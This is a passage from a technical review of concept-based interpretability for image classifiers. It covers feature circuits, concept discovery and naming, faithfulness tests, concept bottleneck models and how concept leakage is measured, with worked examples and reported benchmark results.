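Here m is the class logit minus the average logit, and u′ is the median of u across the dataset. The procedure picks the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the layer before with the strongest links to them, and so on back to the start. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the resulting circuit had features for green in the early layers, for round shapes from layer 6, and for Granny Smiths from layer 9.

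The researchers measured faithfulness as the share of m that the circuit preserves, relative to a circuit with no features, and averaged it over circuits of different sizes. On 1,500 ImageNet images, feature circuits scored 94% for the supervised ViT, 85% for DINOv2 and 82% for CLIP. Circuits of individual neurons scored 61%, 43% and 32%. Correcting noisy gradients accounted for much of the improvement over a simpler procedure. Without this correction, the supervised ViT's feature circuits scored 74%.

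The evidence for the links between features is weaker. One test measured whether removing the chosen features at one layer reduces the chosen features at later layers. The result was 54.5% for the supervised ViT, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. The model also skips the attention layers, so it can show that "green" feeds into "Granny Smith" but not how the information moved between patches.

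### Concepts that change from run to run

The three-crop example was unusually easy because two of the crops each showed only one concept. Suppose every crop contains both concepts, with activations (4, 2, 3), (2, 4, 3) and (2, 2, 2). NMF can reconstruct these exactly with the original directions, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), or equally well with (4, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 3). The pair it finds depends on where the search starts. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the factorisation is generally not unique and that the usual algorithm reaches only a local minimum.

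The same problem arises in SAEs, which have thousands of directions and random starting weights. Fel, Lubana and colleagues reported in *Archetypal SAE* (2025) that training on similar data can produce very different dictionaries. They proposed restricting each direction to a weighted average of real activations. In the example with mixed crops, this would leave (4, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 3) as the only exact solution. That solution would be stable, but each concept would still be a mixture of red and stripes. A simpler precaution is to train several times and trust only the concepts that recur, though a mixture can recur too.

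### Putting names to directions

Factorisation produces concepts without names. Someone can name a concept by looking at the crops in which it is strongest, but those crops may have several things in common. If they all show a red wing, the concept might be redness, wings or the combination.

Vision-language models such as CLIP can name concepts automatically. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that a photograph and a matching caption get similar vectors. CLIP-Dissect names a single channel of a CNN by comparing the channel's activations over many images with the images' similarity to each candidate word. It picks the word whose similarity scores most closely follow the activations. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) found in *CE-FAM* that the best-matching channel often did not locate the concept best, and that the channel that did varied from image to image.

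In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) choose the concepts' names before the factorisation. A language model generates 25 short visual descriptions for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat. The method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), draws a small red circle at each point of a grid on the photograph and uses CLIP to measure how well each marked image matches each description. These similarities form a matrix S, which replaces U, so LAD only has to find non-negative directions W such that A ≈ SWᵀ. Fixing S also removes most of the instability, because the problem then has a single best solution unless some concepts' maps are combinations of the others.

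Akash and colleagues compared LAD with three NMF methods: CRAFT, the older ICE, and FACE, which also trains the reconstruction to preserve the network's predictions. The insertion and deletion tests here work on concepts instead of pixels, and the deletion score measures how much the prediction suffers, so higher is better for both. The results for a ResNet-34 on 500 ImageNet classes were:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
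|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |

The method's deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507 when it learned the strengths instead of taking them from CLIP. On photographs of the retina, LAD had the best deletion score, at 0.954, compared with 0.863 for FACE.

These results support the directions LAD finds, but not the names it gives them. Once LAD has found its directions, swapping the labels "pointy ears" and "green eyes" wouldn't change any of the scores. If CLIP's map for "green eyes" covered the cat's whole face, the direction would probably represent the face, and removing it could still damage the prediction. Like ConEx, LAD can't report anything that the language model didn't list.

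The percentages that LAD displays beside its concepts are shares of the reconstruction, not of the class score. For a single activation, a concept's share is proportional to its strength times the length of its direction. In the earlier mixed crop (2, 2, 2), red and stripes would each get 50%, although red adds 3 to the logit and stripes subtract 1.

CE-FAM, Kuroki and Yamasaki's method, combines many channels for each concept. It trains a small extra network to predict CLIP's image vector from the classifier's activations at several layers. The dot product of that prediction with the text vector for a concept such as "yellow" gives the concept's score, and the gradients of this score produce a heatmap, as in Grad-CAM. To measure a concept's contribution, the method masks the channels that matter most to it, one after another, and records how far the class probability falls.

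CE-FAM's heatmaps were more accurate than those of single channels on Broden, a collection of images with outlined concepts. Kuroki and Yamasaki counted a heatmap as a hit if its overlap with the true region was at least halfway between that of a random map and that of a perfect one. With ResNet-50, and using the best of four candidate maps for each method, CE-FAM had a hit rate of 25% and CLIP-Dissect 20%. For colours, CE-FAM did worse, with 11% against 27%.

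None of these numbers measures faithfulness. Kuroki and Yamasaki examined the contributions only through examples, since nobody knows the true values. In one, the network had labelled an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. CE-FAM gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to the correct class, and covering the yellow regions corrected the label. This is a useful check, but only on one image. The extra network learned to imitate CLIP, so on other images it might pick up information that the classifier's final layer ignores.

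### Whether importance scores predict the effect of removal

If importance scores are accurate, removing a concept with a higher score should change the prediction more. To test this for CRAFT, Fel and colleagues set concepts to zero in order of importance, rebuilt the activation and measured the logit. The logit fell faster when they ranked concepts by Sobol indices than when they ranked them by TCAV scores.

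Hong, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-ICE*, ran a similar test on a network that has to use its concepts. They replaced the final classifier with a module that rebuilds each image patch as a weighted mixture of learned concept vectors, and trained the module to classify. They tested it on 50 bird species from CUB, with 20 concepts learned without annotations. Removing concepts in order of importance lowered accuracy faster than removing them in random order, and adding them in order of importance raised it faster. Both effects were stronger when the network was trained to use fewer concepts per patch.

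Beating a random order is an easy test, however. Hong and colleagues present the mixture weights as contributions, but in the logit, each weight is multiplied by a second number that depends on the class. A concept with a large weight can therefore have little effect on a given class's logit, or even lower it.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests altogether, because setting a concept to zero has the same problems as deleting pixels: it may not remove that concept alone, and the altered activation may be unnatural. They propose asking whether a reader could work out the prediction from the explanation. Their measure, SURF, multiplies each concept's strength u by its importance α for class c and adds up the results:

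estimated logit of class c = Σₖ α_{c,k} u_{c,k}

It then compares the estimates for all classes with the network's actual output. After a softmax, the error ranges from 0 when the probabilities are identical to 1 when they don't overlap.

To test SURF, Kumar and Ahuja built an explanation from the weights of the network's own last layer, so it had to be perfect. Its SURF error was 0, and rose to 0.86 when they replaced the importances with random numbers. The score on the measure that ICE uses remained perfect, because that measure rebuilds the activation from the concepts and doesn't use the importances. Agreement on the top class was also a poor guide, since it stayed at 97.5% with random importances. LAD's accuracy figure also compares top classes after rebuilding the activation, so it can't show that the importances are right either.

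With five concepts per class on a ResNet-50, none of the seven discovery methods that Kumar and Ahuja tested came close to the network's output. SAEs had the lowest error at 0.20, compared with 0.63 for ICE and 0.88 for CRAFT. Finding more concepts did little to help ICE or CRAFT.

CRAFT's result is partly due to the use of Sobol indices as weights. A Sobol index measures a share of variance and was not meant to be used this way. In the mixed crop, multiplying the strengths by the Sobol indices gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, while the true logit is 2, which the weights 3 and −1 would give. SURF also applies each class's concepts to images of other classes, although CRAFT learned them only from images of their own class. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that readers can't calculate a prediction from the displayed numbers than that CRAFT ranks the concepts within a class wrongly. Being unable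 to calculate the prediction is still a serious limitation for a user who wants to know why the network chose one class over another.

A more practical test is whether removing a concept corrects a known fault. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports a graffiti feature in the circuit for "freight car" and similar misleading features in six other ImageNet classes. For each class, the researchers identified the feature from a single image and switched it off. The network became better at distinguishing real members of the class from images with only the misleading cue. The average area under the curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed. A method that analyses each class's whole training set reached 0.917. The researchers chose classes whose misleading cues were already known, so the test shows that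 removing a discovered concept can have the predicted effect, but not how often people would recognise such a concept without knowing what to look for.

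## Networks that predict concepts before the class

Methods such as TCAV and CRAFT examine a finished network and have to estimate how much each concept affected a prediction. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) doesn't need that estimate, because it scores named concepts first and predicts the class from those scores alone. Early versions of the idea fell behind ordinary neural networks in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived it with a simple method that resizes one layer of an ordinary network to have one output per concept and trains those outputs to match concept labels.

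The concept detector g turns an image x into a list of concept scores, and the class head f turns those scores into logits, so the prediction is f(g(x)). In Koh and colleagues' bird model, g was a pretrained CNN and f was a single linear layer, so readers can see how much each concept added to each logit. But the detector is still a deep network, and the design does not show how it computes its score for "red wing".

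### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose a CBM scores three concepts from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) and chooses between two species. The photograph shows a male red-winged blackbird whose black feathers mostly cover its red patch, so the model scores "red wing" at only 0.1. The model's prediction is also uncertain for the eye, which is yellow in male Brewer's blackbirds and dark in red-winged ones.

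| Concept | Score | Weight, red-winged | Weight, Brewer's | Contribution, red-winged | Contribution, Brewer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 0.1 | 4 | −3 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Black body | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Yellow eye | 0.5 | −2 | 2 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Logit | | | | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The model predicts Brewer's blackbird, with a probability of about 79% after the softmax. A birdwatcher who notices the sliver of red can change the "red wing" score from 0.1 to 1, a correction called an intervention. "Red wing" now contributes 4 to the logit for red-winged blackbird and −3 to the logit for Brewer's blackbird, which become 3.9 and −1.1. The prediction changes to red-winged blackbird, with a probability above 99%. Setting "yellow eye" to 0 instead would also have changed the prediction to red-winged blackbird, but with a probability of only 67%. Setting "black body" to 1 would have made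 no difference, because it has the same weight for both species.

Intervening on a concept score shows how the model's prediction depends on that score, not whether the concept causes the outcome in the real world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling in an arthritic knee. Swelling doesn't cause arthritis, but a model can still use it as a sign of arthritis, so correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the prediction.

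### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training image xᵢ comes with a class yᵢ and a list of concept labels cᵢ. Let L_Y be the loss for a wrong class and L_C the loss for wrong concepts, added up over all concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures:

- Independent training fits the head to the true concept labels, by minimising Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ), and separately fits the detector, by minimising Σᵢ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ).
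- Sequential training fits the detector in the same way, then fits the head to the detector's scores, by minimising Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ).
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ)].

In joint training, the weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to class errors. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training, and the concept scores stay close to their labels. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer isn't trained to match the concept names.

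They tested the three procedures on CUB and on knee X-rays. For the X-rays, the model had to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The errors in 2020 were:

| Training | Wrong species, CUB | Root mean square error, X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

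The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but reduced it by two to seven percentage points on the birds. It improved accuracy when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new scenes, with a different type of scene for each species, and then changed which scene went with which species in the test set. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the test birds and the CBMs 48% to 50%. Their explanation is that several species share each concept, so the detector for "red wing" is trained on several backgrounds and is less likely to rely on any one of them.

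### How well corrections worked

Koh and colleagues simulated a helpful expert by replacing predicted concepts with the datasets' labels. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On CUB they corrected whole groups of concepts, such as everything about wing colour, since a person who can see the wing would know all of those at once. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. They chose the groups at random, so many corrections were probably as useless as "black body" in the example.

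The effect of correcting concepts depended on the training procedure. Independent training gave slightly worse X-ray results when no concept was corrected but the best results when all were, because its head had been trained on true concept labels. With joint training and a λ of only 0.01, correcting the concepts made the X-ray grades slightly less accurate. The scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after, so the true values weren't the inputs the head had learned to use. A CBM can therefore be accurate and still make worse predictions when its concepts are corrected.

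The CUB results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. Individual annotations were noisy, so they gave every bird of a species the attributes recorded for most photographs of that species, and kept 112 of the 312 attributes. A "corrected" concept therefore describes the species rather than the bird in the photograph, and partly reveals the class. A female red-winged blackbird is streaky brown, but she would have the same concept labels as the males.

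### Concepts without concept labels

Few image collections have concept labels like those of CUB. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) therefore keeps a trained backbone fixed and builds the detector from concept activation vectors, learned from separate example pictures. The score of a concept is the projection of the image's feature vector a onto the concept's vector v:

score = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

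A linear head learns to predict the class from the concept scores. If the backbone is CLIP, the text vector for "red wing" can serve as the concept vector, so the user needs no example pictures of red wings.

Later methods use language models to come up with the concepts. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) prompts GPT-3 for the important features of each class and filters the results. It then learns a projection from any backbone's features to outputs that correlate with CLIP's similarity scores for the concept texts. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) uses GPT-3 to write 500 sentences per class, at a cost of about 20 cents, and trains only one linear layer on top of CLIP. VLG-CBM (2024) uses an object detector to look for each proposed concept in the training images and trains on the detector's outputs.

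These shortcuts make CBMs easier to build, but the scores may not measure the concepts they are named after. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, using artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square, whose true concepts are known. They compared the usual learned head with an oracle head, which applies the true rule linking concepts to the 36 classes. The oracle head works only if the scores are right because, unlike a learned head, it cannot adapt to wrong ones.

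| Source of the concept scores | Concept accuracy | Accuracy, learned head | Accuracy, oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example pictures from the same images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Example pictures of abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from VLG-CBM's object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

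The detector trained on abstract patterns was 98% accurate on such patterns. It failed on a different kind of picture because the backbone represents "striped" differently there. Every concept bottleneck model (CBM) that takes its example pictures from another collection runs this risk.

The contrast between random errors and CLIP's errors has a mathematical explanation. Let c̃(x) be the machine's concept labels, c(x) the true ones and a(x) the backbone's features. For common losses, when the detector fits the machine's labels as well as it can, the gradient of its true loss is proportional to

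E[(c̃(x) − c(x)) a(x)ᵀ]

Labelling errors average out if they are unrelated to the features. But if the labeller labels a boat in every image that contains water, its errors coincide with the features for water, and the detector learns water under the name "boat". These labellers learned from photographs, which are unlike geometric shapes on a white background, so their errors may be less severe on pictures of birds than on such shapes.

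### Building the bottleneck from a trained network

A language model can also propose concepts that don't help, or that a photograph can't show. One list for photographs of skin lesions included "warm to the touch". *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the concepts from a network that has already learned the task. Its method, M-CBM, trains a sparse autoencoder on the network's features and discards the units that are rarely active.

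For each remaining unit, the method gives GPT-4.1 ten images that activate the unit strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. GPT-4.1 then generates a short name, which can't be the name of a class. The method merges names that mean nearly the same thing, leaving 278 concepts for CUB and 2,648 for ImageNet.

M-CBM trains a new detector to compute its concept scores instead of using the autoencoder's activations, because a name is only a guess about what a unit responds to. GPT-4.1 labels about 1,000 images per concept as showing it or not, and the detector learns from those labels on top of the frozen backbone. A linear head then learns to predict the class. Because the labels depend on the concept names, the names have more influence than they do in LAD. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also extracts concepts from a network's features and has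 a multimodal model name them, but it computes the scores by rebuilding each image's feature vector from a small number of concepts.

How far M-CBM's concept names can be trusted depends on the quality of its labels. On CUB, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human annotations 69% of the time when it labelled 25 images at once, and 74% when it labelled them one by one. Labelling ImageNet one image at a time would have cost about $9,250 instead of $370. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human labels. M-CBM's detector predicted its own machine-made labels well on CUB's test images, with an average area under the curve of 0.90, against 0.62 for a version of VLG-CBM. This shows that the labels are consistent enough to learn, but not that they are correct.

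An M-CBM is a new classifier that takes its concepts from the original network. Its predictions may differ from that network's, so its explanations apply only to its own decisions, not the original network's.

### Letting more through the bottleneck

A strict CBM loses any information that its concept list leaves out. Several designs recover accuracy by giving the head more information, but each makes the explanation less complete or harder to read.

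Concept embedding models replace each score with a vector. The network computes two vectors from the image for every concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. The head receives

p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

for each concept. With 112 concepts and vectors of 16 numbers, that makes 1,792 numbers instead of 112. A user can still intervene by setting p to 0 or 1. But both vectors depend on the image and can contain much more than whether the wing is red, so the user sees a probability while the head uses details that nobody has named.

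A residual connection gives the head direct access to the backbone's features. The hybrid version of the post-hoc CBM, PCBM-h, first trains the concept-based classifier. As *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes it, an added linear layer then predicts the difference between that classifier's output and the correct answer from the features. With concept scores s and features a, the logits are

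W_s s + W_r a

When the concepts are trained first, the second term fits only what they couldn't explain. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a variant in which a single head takes both the concept scores and the features as input. The logits have the same form, but if both sets of weights are trained together, the model can rely mostly on the features.

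In either case, an intervention may fail. After the correction in the blackbird example, the red-winged blackbird led by 5 points. If the features had added 6 points to Brewer's blackbird, the prediction would have stayed wrong, and the concepts wouldn't have shown why. Koh and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that interventions can fail this way, because a direct path from the image can carry its own evidence about the concept the user is correcting.

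The head can also be non-linear, which keeps the bottleneck strict. Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network as the head for the X-rays. Interventions worked better with it than with a linear head, for reasons they couldn't explain, but such a head doesn't show what each concept contributed. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, look for a compromise. They fit an ensemble of decision trees to CLIP's concept scores and use the Hoeffding decomposition to rewrite it as a sum with a separate curve for each concept:

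logit of class c = b_c + Σⱼ h_{c,j}(sⱼ)

In a linear head, every h is a straight line. The fitted curves are often flat at first, rise or fall sharply near some score, then flatten again, as expected if the concept counts as absent below that score and present above it. The method keeps only the concepts whose curves account for most of the variation in the logit, then refits the trees so that most curves only rise or only fall. The reader has to look at a curve instead of a single weight. The tested version also leaves out interactions, such as a red patch that matters only on a black wing.

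The Hoeffding CBM explains a single prediction by finding a minimal set of concepts whose scores guarantee that prediction, whatever the other scores are. In the corrected blackbird example, "red wing" alone is enough. The red-winged blackbird leads by 7 times the score for "red wing" minus 4 times the score for "yellow eye", so its lead is at least 3 when the score for "red wing" is 1.

### Why accuracy needs a limit on concepts

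Most CBM papers report accuracy, but accuracy means little if the head can use an unlimited number of concepts. Suppose the concept scores are s = Pa, where a is the feature vector and P is any invertible matrix. If the original classifier computed the logits Wa, a linear head with the weights WP⁻¹ computes the same logits from the scores, even if P is random and the concept names are meaningless. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that fewer random scores are enough when the features occupy only part of their space. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, various CBMs with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than models that used the same number of random directions.

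Sparsity, meaning that each class depends on only a few concepts, makes this kind of reconstruction much harder and keeps explanations short enough to read. The number of effective concepts (NEC) measures sparsity by counting the non-zero weights in the linear head, averaged over the classes. A limit on NEC is strict when there are few classes, because with three classes an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in total. Images in the same class may also need different concepts. For example, ImageNet's pineapple class includes both a peeled pineapple and one in a field.

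De Santis and colleagues therefore propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which counts concepts per decision. For image i and class r, the contribution of concept k is the absolute value of its score times its weight:

u_k = |s_k(xᵢ) w_{k,r}|

NCC is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to at least a share τ of the total, averaged over all images and classes, usually with τ = 0.95. In one M-CBM prediction of a great grey shrike, "black mask across eyes" contributed 4.64, the next four concepts contributed 1.75, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.23, and the other 273 together contributed nothing. The top three make up 94% of the total and the top four 97%, so the count for this decision is 4. At an NCC of 5, the CUB model uses 271 concepts in all but only a few in a typical decision, though some decisions need more than five because NCC is an average.

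De Santis and colleagues compared M-CBM with earlier methods at an NCC of 5. Every method used a ResNet-18 backbone for CUB and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, except DN-CBM, which takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder on CLIP and only works with a CLIP backbone.

| Model | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, no bottleneck | 76.7% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1% | too costly to run |
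| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM, with a ViT | 48.1% | 60.2% |

M-CBM loses three percentage points of accuracy on CUB and four on ImageNet, while label-free CBMs lose 19 and 14. VLG-CBM normally looks for a concept only in images of the classes that concept was proposed for, which nearly reveals the class, so De Santis and colleagues changed it to check every image. M-CBM's accuracy depends heavily on the model that names and labels the concepts. With an open-weight model instead of GPT-4.1, it was 71.4% on CUB but only 56.8% on ImageNet, below the label-free CBM's.

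The limit on concepts strongly affects the comparison. When De Santis and colleagues averaged results across NCC levels from 5 to 30, the label-free CBM reached 71.1% on CUB, only three points behind M-CBM. Some of that gain probably comes from concept leakage, in which concept scores carry information that the concepts' names don't describe. M-CBM with random phrases as concepts, such as "bird pizza", did worse than M-CBM with its real concepts at an NCC of 3 to 5, but about as well at 10 or more.

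Bénard and colleagues report results at a fixed NEC and average the accuracy over classes, so their figures aren't comparable with M-CBM's. With CLIP's scores and an NEC of 5, the Hoeffding head reached 60.5% on ImageNet, compared with 41.2% for a linear head. At an NEC of 10, the gap was smaller, with 66.9% against 62.1%. On CUB, the linear head was more accurate at both NECs, with 44.1% against 40.4% at an NEC of 5, probably because 30 training photographs per species are too few to fit a curve for each concept.

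## When concept scores carry information they should not

Suppose a concept bottleneck model (CBM) has only one concept, "red wing", for telling four equally common blackbirds apart. Two of the species have a red patch on the wing and two don't. If the head received a plain yes or no, it could find the right pair of species but would have to guess within the pair, so its accuracy would be 50%. Joint training can get around this by giving each species its own score:

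| Species | Red wing | Score | Corrected score | Prediction after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brewer's | no | 0.1 | 0 | Brewer's |
| Rusty | no | 0.3 | 0 | Brewer's |
| Tricolored | yes | 0.7 | 1 | Red-winged |
| Red-winged | yes | 0.9 | 1 | Red-winged |

A linear head can decode the species from this score. If m is a species' usual score and s is the score for the photograph, the logit 2ms − m² is highest for the species whose m is closest to s, so the model labels every bird correctly. The scores also give the right wing colour every time when rounded to yes or no, although their decimals encode the species. But if a user sees the red patch on a tricolored blackbird and sets the score to 1, the prediction changes from the right species to the wrong one. Correcting every score lowers the accuracy from 100% to 50%.

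Concept leakage occurs when a concept score contains information that helps predict the class but isn't part of the concept's meaning. Joint training encourages leakage when the weight λ on concept errors is small, because giving a concept that is present a score of 0.7 instead of 1 then adds little to the loss, while predicting the right species reduces it a lot.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) traces the discovery of leakage to two 2021 papers. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to show that an accurate concept detector may rely on parts of the image unrelated to the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a head can exploit the extra information in continuous scores. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues tried to reduce leakage by predicting the concepts one after another and giving the remaining information a separate channel.

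### Measuring leakage

Mutual information can reveal the code in the blackbird example, which accuracy can't. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the class y, which is 2 bits for four equally likely species. The mutual information I(c; y) is how much knowing c reduces that uncertainty. The true wing colour c supplies 1 bit, because it narrows four species to two, while the leaky score ĉ supplies both bits.

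Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn this difference into a measure called concepts-task leakage (CTL):

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

For the blackbirds, CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. With several concepts, CTL is the average over all of them. A related measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), compares how much information two concept scores share with how much the true concepts share.

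Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on pictures of simple 3D shapes, and both predicted concepts and classes almost perfectly. When they set every concept score to its true value, one model did as well as a head trained on true concepts, and the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. CTL and ICL correctly identified the second model as leakier. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84 for the 3D shapes, and was 0.72 for CUB. For an older measure, which trains extra networks to predict one concept from another's score, the correlation was only 0.44 on CUB and −0.06 on skin lesions. Raising λ reduced leakage in models with continuous scores but never eliminated it.

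Because CTL looks at one concept at a time, it can miss information that only combined scores reveal. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates I(y; ĉ | c), the information all the scores together provide about the class beyond what the true concepts provide. For the blackbirds this is 1 bit. It is harder to estimate for a real network because the result depends on the classifier used for the estimate, and the paper's tests were mostly on synthetic data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) takes a more direct approach, starting with the concepts least related to the class, whose scores should hardly help to predict it. In its example, a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the score for "young".

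A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score (CTL) of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, from one training run each. Another design, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts.

### Swapping detectors and heads

The code in the blackbird example is arbitrary. Another training run might give tricolored blackbirds 0.9 and red-winged ones 0.7, and exchange the scores of the other two species. Both models would be perfectly accurate, but combining one model's detector with the other's head would misclassify every bird. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, test for leakage by swapping detectors and heads between models in this way.

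The CUB experiment used five joint CBMs that differed only in their random initialization. Each had a linear head and an Inception-v3 CNN, pretrained on ImageNet, as its detector. The models were trained on the usual 112 attributes with full concept supervision and λ = 1. With their own heads, the detectors reached an average accuracy of 70.7%. When they were paired with the other models' heads, the average across the 20 pairs was 70.2%, a loss of 0.49 points. The differences between pairs came mostly from one weak detector, which stayed at about 67% with every head.

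This is good evidence that the five models don't encode extra information in their concept scores, but the test is easy to pass on CUB. When the heads received the true attributes, they identified 99.5% of the birds, so the attributes together almost determine the species. If a detector learns those attributes, encoding anything else in its scores would do little to help identify the species.

The synthetic experiment is more revealing. Each picture contains one circle, square or triangle, in one of three colours and one of two sizes, on the left or the right, which gives ten yes-or-no concepts. The model chooses between five classes defined by shape and colour, so chance accuracy is 20%. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez lowered λ and repeated the swaps. They also tested a remedy that trains each detector with five heads at once.

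| λ | Training | Accuracy, own head | Accuracy, swapped head | Concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One head | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 1 | Five heads | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | One head | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.1 | Five heads | 100% | 48.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.01 | One head | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| 0.01 | Five heads | 100% | 27.1% | 52.9% |

With weak supervision, the models still solve the task almost perfectly, but a swap reduces their accuracy to chance. Their concept scores describe the pictures less accurately than a detector that always answered "absent", which would be right 60% of the time because each picture contains four of the ten concepts. The standard deviation across swaps was about 24 points at λ = 0.01, because a few pairs of models happened to have similar codes.

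The swap test can't detect a shortcut that every training run learns. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez themselves mention the case of wings that always appear against a blue background. All five detectors could then base their wing scores on the background, and swapping them would not hurt performance.

### Do the heads distinguish between concepts?

A head might also classify photographs by how many concepts are present, regardless of which ones, if some species tend to have more than others. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez checked for this with two permutation tests on the CUB heads. One shuffles the order of the concepts, so the value for "red wing" may go into the input for "yellow eye". The other shuffles each concept's values among the photographs, which keeps every concept as common as before but breaks up the combinations. Over 1,000 repetitions of each test, average accuracy was about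 0.5%, which is chance for 200 species, compared with 98% to 100% on the unshuffled labels.

The heads therefore depend on which concepts are present. Both tests use the true labels as input, so they do not test the detectors. In a separate check, the detectors recognised each of the 112 concepts better than chance, with an average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for present and absent concepts) of 0.91.

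### Where the detectors disagree

Detectors that are interchangeable on average can still disagree about a particular bird. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, five detectors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez measure such disagreement with the binary entropy

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is 0 for a certain answer and 0.69 for a probability of one half. The entropy of the average probability, 0.52, is 0.69. The average entropy of the five separate answers is only 0.22, and this part is the aleatoric uncertainty, meant to reflect ambiguity in the image itself. The remaining 0.47 is the epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the models have not learned. It is high here because four of the five detectors are confident but contradict one another.

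The head labelled this bird a shiny cowbird, another dark species. To see how much the legs contributed to the uncertainty about the species, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez replaced all five detectors' scores for "grey legs" with the average score and recalculated the disagreement about the label. It fell by 0.18, one of the largest effects of any single concept. Over the whole test set, disagreement about the concepts was strongly correlated with disagreement about the species (a rank correlation of 0.93), and predictions with more disagreement were more often wrong (a correlation of −0.46 with correctness). But five detectors that relied on the same shortcut would agree, so low disagreement doesn't show that a concept score measures the concept it is named after.

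### Training one detector with several heads

Using five classification heads makes a private code between the detector and any one head less useful. The detector learns from the heads' average classification loss, so a code helps only if every head can use it. Linear heads trained on the same scores converge to the same solution even from different starting points, so each head receives the scores with a random 20% set to zero. This also prevents a head from relying on a single concept or on the total number of concepts present.

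At λ = 0.1 this nearly doubled accuracy after a swap, from 26% to 49%, but the detectors' concept scores were barely better than always predicting "absent". A further training stage penalises heads for sensitivity to concepts that the detectors recognise poorly or disagree about. It raised accuracy after a swap only to 50.5%, and on CUB it lowered ordinary accuracy from 71.4% to 69.2%. Strong concept supervision worked much better than either remedy in the synthetic task, so the remedies matter mainly where good concept labels are scarce.

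### When the score misses its own concept

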